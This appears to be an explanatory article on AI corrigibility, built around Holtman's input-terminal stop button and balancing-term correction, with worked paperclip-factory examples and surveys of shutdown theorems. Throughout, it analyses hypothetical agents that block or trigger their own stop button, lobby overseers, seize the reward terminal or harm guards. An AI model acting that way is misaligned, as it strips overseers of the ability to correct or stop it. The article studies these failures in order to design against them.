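# Emergency-stop buttons that send an AI agent a new reward function

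## The input terminal and the stop button

The emergency stop button on a lathe or an escalator halts the machine at once by cutting the power. An AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, can also be stopped by changing its goal while the power stays on. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that takes its goal from an input terminal, a device through which authorised people tell it what to pursue. A button on the terminal sends the agent a new goal, written in advance by people, which is to stop. Holtman designed this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed humans at general problem solving, which he treated as hypothetical. The case for the design rests on mathematical argument and simulations of toy worlds.

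The work belongs to the study of *corrigibility*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term in *Corrigibility* for AI systems that cooperate with what their makers regard as a correction, even when the systems' goals give them reason to resist. A corrigible agent does not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people.

### An agent that maximises reward

The mathematics starts from a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process, in which time is divided into steps. For example, an agent might run a paperclip factory. A *state* is the condition of the world at one step, such as four tonnes of wire in store, nine presses running and one broken. An *action* is something the agent can do in that step, such as ordering more wire. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. A crude policy would be to order wire whenever the store falls below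 one tonne and otherwise run the presses. A *reward function* gives each step a number based on the states before and after it, such as one point per new paperclip. The model also needs P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the factory, P would include the chance that new wire arrives on time, which might be nine in ten.

The agent receives a reward at every step and adds them up, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, ten paperclips in the next step count for as much as nine in this one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when the agent might run for ever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. An agent with γ = 0 considers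 only the current step's reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that designers commonly choose a value close to 1 so that later rewards still count. The choice of γ matters for stopping because a stop affects the rewards still to come.

*Value* is the discounted sum of future reward that the agent expects from a given state if it acts as well as it can. A factory that can turn out ten paperclips at every step for ever has, at γ = 0.9, a value of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. In symbols, with R for the reward function and V* for value:

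V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, s′) + γV*(s′)]

For each action, the agent adds the reward for the current step to the discounted value of the next state, then averages this sum over the states the action might lead to. It chooses the action with the highest average.

Suppose the agent could shut the presses for one step to overhaul them, and afterwards make twelve paperclips a step instead of ten. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the overhaul yields nothing now and 0.9 × 120 = 108 later, against 100 for carrying on, so the agent overhauls the presses. At γ = 0.5, carrying on is worth 20 and the overhaul 12, so the agent keeps the presses running. Without being told to, the agent will maintain its machines, or take any other action, when the discounted gain in later reward exceeds the reward it gives up now.

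Holtman defines his agents by the best possible policy, which keeps the definitions short. A real agent would have to learn P from observation and use a reasonably good policy instead, because computing the best one is usually intractable.

### What the terminal sends

In Holtman's setup, the terminal continuously sends the current reward function to the agent's *compute core*, the hardware and software that receive the signal and choose the agent's actions. While the agent runs, authorised people can upload a better reward function, which the terminal then sends instead. The emergency-stop button uses the same channel. Pressing it makes the terminal immediately send a *stop reward function* prepared in advance, so nobody has to write or check anything during an emergency.

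After a press, the agent keeps choosing the actions it expects to earn the most reward, so it comes to rest only if the stop reward function scores resting above everything else. Holtman also describes a more familiar stop button, which switches the agent from a "go" mode to a "stop" mode, where it performs an empty action at every step. Unlike the input terminal, this button cannot redirect the agent.

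Uploading a new reward function doesn't have to involve writing code. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, imagines a friendlier terminal that takes spoken remarks, such as a request for coffee or an order never to drive over the cat again, and turns them into a new reward function.

People would want an input terminal and a stop button because they are unlikely to write a good reward function at the first attempt. In Holtman's example, the owners of an agent want it to maximise human happiness but can find no way to encode happiness directly, so they start it with a reward function that counts smiling humans. The agent discovers that drugs can make people smile, and exploits this. The owners notice and use the terminal to upload a version that counts only smiling humans who are not on such drugs. This version still measures smiles, so it probably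 has other loopholes, and the owners may soon have to update it again. The stop button is useful when the owners can see that something has gone wrong but don't yet know how to fix the reward function.

Loopholes of this kind occur in very simple systems. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up oscillations from nearby computers.

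The terminal has limits even when it works perfectly. Holtman warns that people might not survive the discovery of some loopholes in the reward function, and it would then be too late to upload a better one. The agent will also accept foolish uploads if they are authorised. Holtman regards this as intended behaviour, because the design aims to leave people in control even if they use that control badly.

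### The signal, the hardware and the fixed outer function

The word "terminal" could mean a stream of data or a physical object, and Holtman's model separates the two. It splits the state into i, the signal that the compute core receives, and x, everything else. The terminal's casing and wiring, the button, and the factory all belong to x, as do the people who might press the button and what they are thinking. As long as the terminal works, i equals the last reward function that somebody uploaded. If a forklift crushes the terminal, i may not change when someone presses the button.

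This division limits what a proof about the agent can establish. Suppose a designer shows that the agent gains nothing by changing i. The result covers only the signal inside the core, so the agent may still have a use for the terminal as scrap metal for making paperclips.

Inside the agent there is another division, between the reward function that people can replace and the one they cannot. The *container reward function* is built into the agent, and Holtman intends it to stay the same for the agent's whole life. It gives instructions for using the *uploaded reward function*, the one the terminal is currently sending, which he calls the payload reward function. The simplest container reward function is

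R(i, x, x′) = i(x, x′)

The container reward function applies whatever function is arriving now to the change from x to x′. Suppose the terminal sends "one point per new paperclip" during steps 0 to 5, and a press then makes it send the stop reward function. The container reward function scores steps 0 to 5 by paperclips and every step from 6 onward by the stop reward function, but nothing in the container changes at step 6. Strictly speaking, the agent's goal all along was to maximise the discounted sum of container rewards, which meant making paperclips while the terminal was sending the first function.

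This arrangement addresses an old worry that a capable agent will protect its goal against any change. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, constructed an agent that protects its fixed outer function and leaves people free to change the goal inside it. The one-line container above is unsafe, though, because an agent that follows it can gain by influencing what people upload. The safer designs treat a change in i differently.

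### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Before Holtman, Soares and colleagues had reduced the problem to a model with three moments. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work and another for shutting down. (A utility function scores a whole course of events; for Holtman's agents it is the discounted sum of rewards.) The task is to combine the two so that the resulting agent meets at least these requirements:

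1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The normal goal of an agent with an input terminal is the reward function people uploaded for ordinary work, and the stop reward function defines shutdown.

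The second and third requirements are stricter than a ban on bad behaviour because they concern the agent's incentives. Soares and colleagues considered but rejected penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. A penalised agent still gains from any interference the penalty doesn't cover, so it has reason to search for some, and they thought it a mistake to run a search that would harm people if it succeeded. The fourth requirement rules out an obvious workaround, in which the agent shuts down when told to but first starts a second agent that has no button. The fifth is needed because a machine that never did anything would satisfy the other four.

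Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements. They assumed that the programmers already had a satisfactory utility function for shutting down, but called this assumption unrealistic because safe shutdown is hard to define. They used the button as a small formal case for studying correction in general, and did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real agents.

Their list is still the usual standard. Nayebi (2026) restates it as the definition of corrigibility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports a design that meets the first three requirements and the fifth, with an extension for the fourth. The third requirement is the most open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, leaves it out of his formulation, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to shut it down. That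 seems right for an agent that reports a fault it has found, but an agent that benefits from being stopped has a reason to create one, which is the danger that worried Soares and colleagues.

The five requirements are best read as a minimum. In their broader account of corrigibility, Soares and colleagues also expect an agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least to tell its programmers about it. Carey and Everitt (2023), as summarised in *Corrigibility Transformation*, add that the agent should keep people informed enough to know when to ask for a shutdown, and that the shutdown itself should do no harm. Holtman reports that his agents satisfy the five requirements, but acknowledges a case in which an agent that provably satisfies them is still less corrigible than one would like.

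A limited machine can easily meet the minimum. A self-driving car needs an off switch, and a body that cannot damage the switch or keep people away from it. This is harder to ensure for an agent that can acquire new means of acting, and in Holtman's view any sufficiently advanced agent with an Internet connection can do that. Such an agent can predict the stop signal like any other future event and act before it arrives. The signal i is part of the state, so P covers how it will change. P also covers what the people at the terminal notice, what they conclude and how long they take to reach the button. Some of the agent's actions shift those probabilities. If pressing the button would raise or lower the reward the agent expects, the same calculation that favored overhauling the presses can favor influencing whether the button is pressed.

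## Why a capable agent might block the stop or trigger it

Suppose the agent in the paperclip factory, whose value is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9, follows the one-line container reward function. The agent can predict that people will press the stop button at the end of the current step. It could spend the step permanently disabling the button, but it would make no paperclips during that step.

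### What a stop is worth to the agent

Suppose the stop reward function gives 0 for a step at rest and a negative reward for any other step. The agent will come to rest when it receives this function, and its value from then on will be 0. If it allows the press, it gets a total of 10, from the ten paperclips it makes now. If it blocks the press, it gets nothing now but keeps its ordinary value from the next step onward, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 now, so it blocks the press. It would even try a method that might fail, as long as the chance of success was better than one in nine.

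The designers might respond by making rest more attractive. Suppose the new stop reward function gives 20 for each step at rest, for a value of 200, and nobody plans to press the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 100. Spending the current step driving a forklift to the button and pressing it is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180. So the agent presses the button, and the factory stops although nothing was wrong with it.

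The agent blocks the stop when its ordinary value is sufficiently higher than its value under the stop reward function, and triggers the stop when it is sufficiently lower. In either case, the discounted gap between the two values must be larger than the reward the agent gives up by interfering. If it gives up 10, the gap before discounting has to exceed about 11, so the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward for resting is between roughly 8.9 and 11.1 per step.

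A designer could choose a middle reward of 10, but the right amount changes with the state of the factory. If an overhaul raises output to twelve paperclips a step, the ordinary value rises to 120. Allowing a button press is then worth 12 + 0.9 × 100 = 102 and blocking it is worth 0.9 × 120 = 108, so the agent blocks it. If half the factory's machines break beyond repair, the ordinary value falls to 50, and the agent does better by pressing the button itself, which is worth 90.

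Holtman calls this kind of motive a *direct incentive*, meaning that the agent wants to control the signal because the signal itself changes its expected reward. An *indirect incentive* comes from something else the agent is trying to do, such as threaten people, which works better if they can't reach the button. The rest of this section covers direct incentives.

### An agent that enters its own reward function

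So far the agent could choose between only two reward functions, both written by people. Holtman's example of an unsafe design, ITF (for "factual input terminal"), can also enter a function of its own. ITF is "factual" in that it plans with a realistic model of how the terminal's signal will change, including changes it could cause itself.

In each step, Holtman's agent can either make ten paperclips or use the terminal to enter a new reward function that gives 10^10000 per step, whatever happens. Over two steps at a discount factor of 0.9, making paperclips yields at most 10 + 9 = 19. Entering the new function yields nothing in the current step and 0.9 × 10^10000 in the next. The agent therefore enters the new function, after which it has no reason to make more paperclips.

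People would presumably try to prevent this, and the agent can predict that too. Holtman points out that the agent would start a fight even if it gave itself only a 1% chance of winning. A hundredth of 0.9 × 10^10000 is 9 × 10^9997, still far more than 19. Any chance above about 2 in 10^9999 would be enough.

A penalty for harming people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the first uploaded reward function subtracts a million points for each person harmed, and a hundred people are guarding the terminal. Harming all of them would lose the agent 100 million points, a nine-digit number, while the 1% chance of success adds a number with 9,998 digits to its expected reward. The designers could raise the penalty, but the agent could then enter a function that gives a larger reward. The penalty is also part of the uploaded reward function, so once the agent replaces that function, it loses no points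 for harming people to keep them away from the terminal.

Capping the reward helps somewhat. If the terminal rejected any function that gave more than 1,000 a step, seizing it would be worth at most 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000. A 1% chance of that is worth 90, less than the 100 from making paperclips, if losing the fight means a stop worth 0. A large penalty for harm could also outweigh the gain from seizing the terminal. But 9,000 is still ninety times the value of making paperclips, so the agent would keep looking for a reliable and harmless way in, such as learning the password.

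The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described a similar flaw more than a decade earlier. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a chess robot has an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and increase the count directly. Omohundro proposed defining the goal by what should happen in the world. In the factory, this would mean an agent that always counted paperclips, whatever the terminal was sending. Such an agent would gain nothing by entering Holtman's enormous function and would never press its own stop button, but it would have a reason to block every press and every upload that meant fewer paperclips.

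### Do most goals give an agent a reason to keep running?

Omohundro thought that this resistance would be very common. His chess robot plays no more chess once someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such dispositions "drives", by which he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the general idea *instrumental convergence*: agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. Thorstad breaks the argument about shutdown into three steps:

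1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. Avoiding shutdown is a form of self-preservation, so these agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, an earlier shutdown necessarily reduces how much of the goal it achieves. This opening premise is hard to deny for a goal like making paperclips for ever, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) mentions exceptions: a task that is already complete, a second system that can take over, and a goal that itself favours authorised interruption. If a replacement agent would go on making ten paperclips a step, an agent that counted everyone's paperclips would allow the press, because it would expect 100 paperclips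 from allowing it and 90 from blocking it.

According to the same analysis, an agent that would do better by continuing may have no action that affects the interruption, so its preference alone doesn't show that it will block the stop. In the factory example, the agent does have such an action, because it can disable the button.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied mathematically which actions in a fixed environment are optimal under most of the reward functions an agent could have there. Shutdown is optimal under relatively few of them because it leads to a state that the agent can never leave. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that can enter the room on its left, enter the room on its right or shut down. The agent may be able to go on to other places from either room, but not after shutdown.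 For example, suppose an agent that cares only about the long run can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is "off". If each state is equally likely to carry the highest reward, "off" is the best choice for one reward function in ten.

That claim is about the space of possible goals, and it is of limited help in predicting what a particular agent will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that even when an agent's desires are picked at random, rationality only biases it towards certain choices, including those that preserve its present desires. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that instrumental convergence is partly true, but argues that in many situations no option clearly brings more power than the others, so the thesis predicts nothing there. The thesis is more predictive where an agent has a chance of near-absolute power. Holtman's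 ITF agent is in something like that position, since whoever controls the terminal controls all its future reward.

Thorstad's own objection is that an agent may have several goals, and self-preservation might help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Showing that survival serves some goal therefore doesn't show that it serves the whole set, and the argument needs an extra premise about what the goals are and how much each one weighs. That inference is even weaker for the shutdowns he is concerned with, which would avert an existential catastrophe, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have.

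This is a fair criticism of a claim about agents in general. But if an agent only maximises its uploaded reward function, respect for people's wishes affects its choices only if somebody has written it into that function. Suppose the function subtracts 100 points for blocking a press. In the original example, blocking then yields 90 − 100 = −10 and allowing the press yields 10, so the agent leaves the button alone. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the factory's value is 1,000, blocking yields 990 − 100 = 890, and the agent blocks the press again. So a competing goal can keep the agent from resisting only if it outweighs everything the agent might gain by carrying on and covers every method of blocking the agent might find.

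### Goals that fit the training data

Holtman's agent receives its goal through a terminal, but most AI systems today acquire whatever goals they have through training, and people can't simply look up what those goals are. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether training would remove the tendency to avoid shutdown.

Many different goals can explain the same good behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, training rewards an agent for reaching a coin that always lies at the end of the level. The agent might learn to seek the coin or to run to the end, and nobody could tell which during training. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.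 They assume that the agent learns one of these at random, each with equal probability.

The next case is an agent in a state it has never met, from which it can reach only other unfamiliar states. One action is certain to shut it down. The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5, once, and the agent could instead go to a state that gives 0.3 at every step and stay there. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown gives 0.3 and staying in the other state is worth 5 × 10 = 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. The agent met neither state in training, so both reward functions fit the training data equally well.

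The swap works with every state the agent can reach and keep returning to, provided the discount factor is high enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single one. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown (nine in ten if n is 9).

Thorstad disputes the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake, a situation they have never faced before. The person could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. The chance of walking away is higher than one in four, because the person has learned from other situations that stealing and cruelty are wrong. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent that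 has learned to honour requests to stop in familiar settings may well do so in an unfamiliar one.

The objection succeeds against the figure of n/(n + 1), which depends entirely on counting goals as equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar list that assumption among the simplifications they would like to see relaxed, along with non-negative rewards and the complete break between training and the new situation. Thorstad grants that current training may give systems too little experience of shutdown requests. The factory agent's case doesn't depend on how likely a goal is to emerge from training, because people uploaded its goal. Under that goal, blocking the press is worth 90 and allowing it is worth 10.

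### Thornley's theorem

It is possible to do without any claim about which goals are common. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked what follows if an agent merely has some preference about whether the button ends up pressed. His agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability of one, or try to cause a press, which raises it. In the basic version these actions cost nothing and change nothing except that probability. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

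1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do or get after each action and choosing accordingly.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button. It cares only about what happens as a result.
4. If it regards two outcomes as equally good, it doesn't mind when probability moves from one to the other.
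5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
6. If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

From these six conditions he proves that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and that an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one. The factory agent meets all six, as long as its uploaded reward function doesn't mention the button. Suppose the chance of a press is 50%, and the agent can lower it to 10% or raise it to 90%. If continuing to run is worth 100 and the stop is worth 0, then leaving the button alone yields 50 at the next step, trying to prevent a press yields 90, and trying to cause one yields 10, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If the stop is worth 200, the figures are 150, 110 and 190, and the agent tries to cause a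 press.

An agent could avoid this result by having no preference either way. Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent would rarely be so neutral, if it can rank any two prospects or call them equal. He imagines an agent that discovers facts. It might find zero to five before an early shutdown, or zero to five in a longer run, and in both cases it prefers more facts to fewer. That makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent can be neutral about at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference and therefore a reason to interfere. The factory agent is in the same position when it loses nothing by interfering, because then it leaves the button alone only if the stop and the ordinary work have exactly the same value.

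In practice, interference takes time and resources, but this won't necessarily deter the agent. Under Thornley's third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere. For example, an agent that would give up 50 facts in this step to discover 101 in the next will also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

A very impatient agent might therefore be safe. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a threshold for the discount factor, above which an agent with the wrong goals gains by confronting people. In the factory, with a stop worth 0, the threshold for blocking the button is 0.5. But the agent will shut the presses for a step to overhaul them only if its discount factor is above 0.83, so any agent patient enough to maintain its machines is also patient enough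 to block the button. Thornley expects that impatience will make agents safer but less useful in other settings too, and that the approach will work only if people can ensure that interfering requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

Another option is to drop the third assumption and train the agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. Like the penalties that Soares and colleagues rejected, the trained aversion might cover only some kinds of interference, so an agent that never physically blocks the button could still set up a decoy. The aversion might also be too weak to hold when the agent meets a much larger opportunity than any in training.

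Thorstad replies to Thornley that people who want an agent to stop will usually tell it so, and that the request can change what the agent prefers. When his dog finds something disgusting, it would rather eat it than drop it, but once he asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to let go and does. A request to shut down could affect an agent in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may turn out badly, so the agent may expect less from doing so. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between complying with a request and defying it, which contradicts the third assumption. Thorstad says that anyone defending the theorem's relevance to catastrophes would have to argue that agents will be badly mistaken about what people want or largely unconcerned about it.

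The factory agent is unconcerned by design, unless its uploaded reward function changes that. It can still learn from a request, but only about paperclips. Suppose people reach for the button because a boiler is about to explode, and the agent infers a 95% chance that carrying on will destroy the factory. Blocking the press is then worth only 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, less than the 10 from allowing it, so the agent allows it. Now suppose people reach for the button because they have realised that they don't want any more paperclips. This gives the agent no evidence about how many paperclips it can make, so blocking is still worth 90 and allowing is still worth 10. People need the terminal most in cases like this one, where the reward function itself is the mistake. Thorstad's point applies more strongly to a different design, in which the agent treats its goal as uncertain and looks to people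 for evidence about it.

Thornley offers his theorems as a guide for designers, since any agent guaranteed not to tamper with its button must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Most of these are hard to give up. An agent would be of little use if it didn't think one step ahead or didn't prefer better odds of getting what it wants. He sees some promise in giving up the first condition, that preferences don't depend on what else is on offer. Stuart Armstrong's 2015 proposal does this by adding a correcting term to the agent's utility function. The term varies with the circumstances so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. In the factory, it would have to track the agent's value as it rises to 120 after an overhaul and falls to 50 after a breakdown, which a fixed reward for resting cannot do.

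## Compensating the agent for a change of reward function

The paperclip agent expects a value of 100 from ordinary work, and it leaves the button alone if the stop reward function has a value between about 89 and 111. The range is this wide only because interfering takes a whole step and loses the agent ten paperclips. If the agent lost only one paperclip by blocking or pressing the button, the value would have to lie between about 98.9 and 101.1. In the model used by Soares and colleagues too, the less the agent loses by manipulating the button, the more exactly the designers have to match the two values.

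In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman tried to match the rewards before and after the button press by hand in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car it builds before people press the button, and loses 2 for each one it builds afterwards. It can also build electric cars, or give up one car in ten to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5, in steps of 0.5. The agent lobbied for a later press when this reward was below 2, and for an earlier one when it was above 2. It stopped lobbying only at 2, where an electric car built after the press earns as much as a petrol car built before it.

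The designers would have to find this setting before they start the agent, and it would go out of date whenever the factory's prospects changed. They can't wait until they press the button to choose it, because the agent could then try to influence their choice.

### Letting the agent calculate the compensation

In *Utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong (2010) proposed having the agent calculate its own compensation. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of defection. Before defecting, a capable system would take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong's solution was to edit the system's utility function so that it would value an explosion exactly as much as no explosion. For every outcome in which the explosives go off, the edit subtracts the average utility the system expects if they go off and adds the average it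 expects if they don't. People can make this edit without understanding what the utility function rewards.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the method to an agent that receives a signal to switch from one utility function, u, to another, v. From then on it maximises

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails)

where E stands for the agent's expectation. In the factory, u counts paperclips and v is the stop reward function. If the stop has a value of 0, the agent gets a one-time payment of 100 − 0 = 100 when the signal arrives. If the stop has a value of 200, the payment is 100 − 200 = −100. Either way it expects 100 in total, as it did before the signal. The method needs these expectations to be finite, because otherwise the subtraction has no meaning.

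Armstrong's method changes what the agent values and leaves its beliefs accurate. It would be simpler to make the agent believe that nobody will ever press the button, but Armstrong objected that this condition is hard to define in basic terms and that false beliefs in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects.

Compensation also removes a reason for the agent to prepare for the new reward function before it arrives. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert venue and later works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. At the door, it loses a point if it asks for identification, or if a random check on one guest in a hundred shows that it made a mistake. Giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough earns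 it about 0.50 points per guest over the whole evening. Giving them to everyone earns 0.99, so the robot gives wristbands to teenagers. To prevent this, the robot is compensated when it moves to the bar with a reward equal to what it could still have expected from the door reward minus what it now expects from the bar reward. This cancels the gain from serving extra drinks, and the robot goes back to judging guests by how old they look.

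### The utility-indifference design

Soares and colleagues put Armstrong's method into their model, where the button press comes between two actions by the agent. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N, the function for normal work. If somebody does, it is U_S, the function for shutting down, plus a correction that depends on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a)

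Once the button is pressed, the agent can no longer change the correction, so it does best by shutting down. Before then, it expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, and it won't give up any normal utility to change the odds of a press.

The agent can still gain by choosing *when* the press comes. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E(U_N | no press) rises to 10. The correction now gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news". An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

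The correction can also make what the agent builds unsafe. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machines obey a stop signal would take a little extra effort. Machines that ignored the signal would do very badly by U_S, but the correction would fully compensate the agent for this. So the agent won't make the effort, however small it is and however dangerous the machines are.

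When Holtman simulated this correction, he found that it can require dividing by zero. It depends on the value the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, and an agent that is certain of a press gives that case a probability of zero. When the simulator used 0 for the missing value, the agent lobbied to delay the press at every level of lobbying power he tried. Armstrong's 2015 method avoids dividing by zero by passing the signal through a chance device that has a tiny probability of blocking it, so the switch can always fail.

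Holtman also tried leaving out the conditions "press" and "no press". At low lobbying power the agent behaved well, but at higher power it lobbied for an *earlier* press. This version starts its calculation one step before the press, and in that step a lobbying agent built nine petrol cars. The cars are worth +18 under the normal function and −18 under the stop function, so the subtraction gives the agent a bonus of 36. The discount factor makes this bonus worth more if it comes sooner.

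### The balancing term

Holtman's own correction starts from the state in which the change has already happened. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman applies it to an input terminal that can send any reward function. Besides the current signal, i, the compute core receives p, the signal from the previous step. If they differ, the uploaded reward function has just changed. The container reward function is

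i(x, x′) if i = p

i(x, x′) + Vₚ − Vᵢ if i ≠ p

Vₚ is the value an agent would have, starting from the present state, if it used p forever regardless of what the terminal sent. Vᵢ is defined the same way for i. The balancing term is Vₚ − Vᵢ, which the agent receives once, in the step when the new function arrives. By the next step p equals i, and the container again applies only the uploaded reward function.

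The total after a change works out as follows:

1. The agent receives Vₚ − Vᵢ. Both values depend only on the state it is already in, so none of its actions can now alter the amount.
2. It can therefore add to its reward only by doing well under i. The most it can expect from that is Vᵢ.
3. Its total is Vᵢ + Vₚ − Vᵢ = Vₚ, which is what it would have expected if the change had never come.

The table applies this to the two earlier cases from the paperclip factory.

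| Case | Agent's choice | Without the balancing term | With the balancing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop worth 0, press coming | Allow the press | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × (0 + 100 − 0) = 100 |
| Stop worth 0, press coming | Block the press | 90 | 90 |
| Stop worth 200, no press coming | Leave the button alone | 100 | 100 |
| Stop worth 200, no press coming | Press the button | 180 | 0.9 × (200 + 100 − 200) = 90 |

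The agent now allows the press in the first case and leaves the button alone in the second. The balancing term also adjusts when the factory's ordinary value changes. After an overhaul raises that value to 120, allowing a press is worth 120 and blocking it is worth 108. After a breakdown lowers it to 50, leaving the button alone is worth 50 and pressing it is worth 45.

The term also removes the agent's motive to enter a reward function of its own. If it enters the function that gives 10^10000 per step, Vᵢ is enormous, but the balancing term subtracts all of it, and the agent is left with 0.9 × 100 = 90, less than the 100 from making paperclips. The agent also cannot collect the compensation repeatedly by pressing the button and then restoring the old function. It gets 100 for pressing the button, but switching back adds a balancing term of 0 − 100, which cancels everything it would earn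 from making paperclips again.

Starting from the present state also changes the coin example. If the coin has landed tails and the arm has pressed the button, Vₚ reflects the tails, so the compensation is 0 and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. Holtman simulated a similar bet, in which the agent could win twenty cars or none instead of its usual ten, with an arm that would press the button after a loss. The agent with the correction from Soares and colleagues took the bet even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent refused it at 40% and took it at 60%, as it would have without the arm. It still built the arm, because the arm came with the bet and took no extra resources. Holtman's remedy is to make such an arm take many resources to build and to let the agent place the bet without it.

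### Two proved properties

Holtman proves two properties of this agent, which he labels S1 and S2.

**S1.** In every state, the agent takes the same action as an agent that will use the present uploaded reward function for ever.

S1 requires the p signal in each step to equal the i signal in the step before (condition C1), so that the core always has a correct record of the previous function. The discount factor must also be below 1, and the rewards must not grow so fast that the sums become infinite.

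The proof first shows that the agent's value under the container reward function is always Vₚ. It does so by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. With no steps left, both values are 0. Now suppose the claim holds for n steps. With n + 1 steps left, the agent picks the action with the highest average of

i(x, x′) + Vₚ − Vᵢ + γ × (the value of the next state)

By assumption, the value of the next state is what an agent would expect from using that state's p for ever, and by C1 that p is the present i. The balancing term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. Without it, the expression is exactly what an agent that used i for ever would maximise, so the two agents choose the same action. The highest average of the remaining terms is Vᵢ, and adding the balancing term back gives Vₚ, so the claim also holds for n + 1 steps. Holtman then lets the number of steps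 grow without limit. (His appendix prints Vᵢ in place of Vₚ at this last stage. This looks like a slip, since the induction gives Vₚ and S1 follows only from Vₚ.)

**S2.** The agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signal from the terminal.

Holtman makes S2 precise by comparing two worlds that differ only in how the future signal is determined. For example, the factory's owners might decide what to upload in one world, and a coin toss might decide in the other. S2 means that the agent takes the same action in both. It requires C1 and a second condition, C2, which says that a change of the signal inside the core affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. A gauge that read the core's memory and cut the factory's power whenever it found the stop reward function would violate C2. The agent would then have a reason to keep that function out of the core, since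 a power cut would reduce paperclip production.

S2 follows from S1. The agent chooses as if it will use i forever, and i scores only changes in the rest of the world. Given C2, the future signal does not affect those changes, so the probabilities of the different signals do not affect the calculation.

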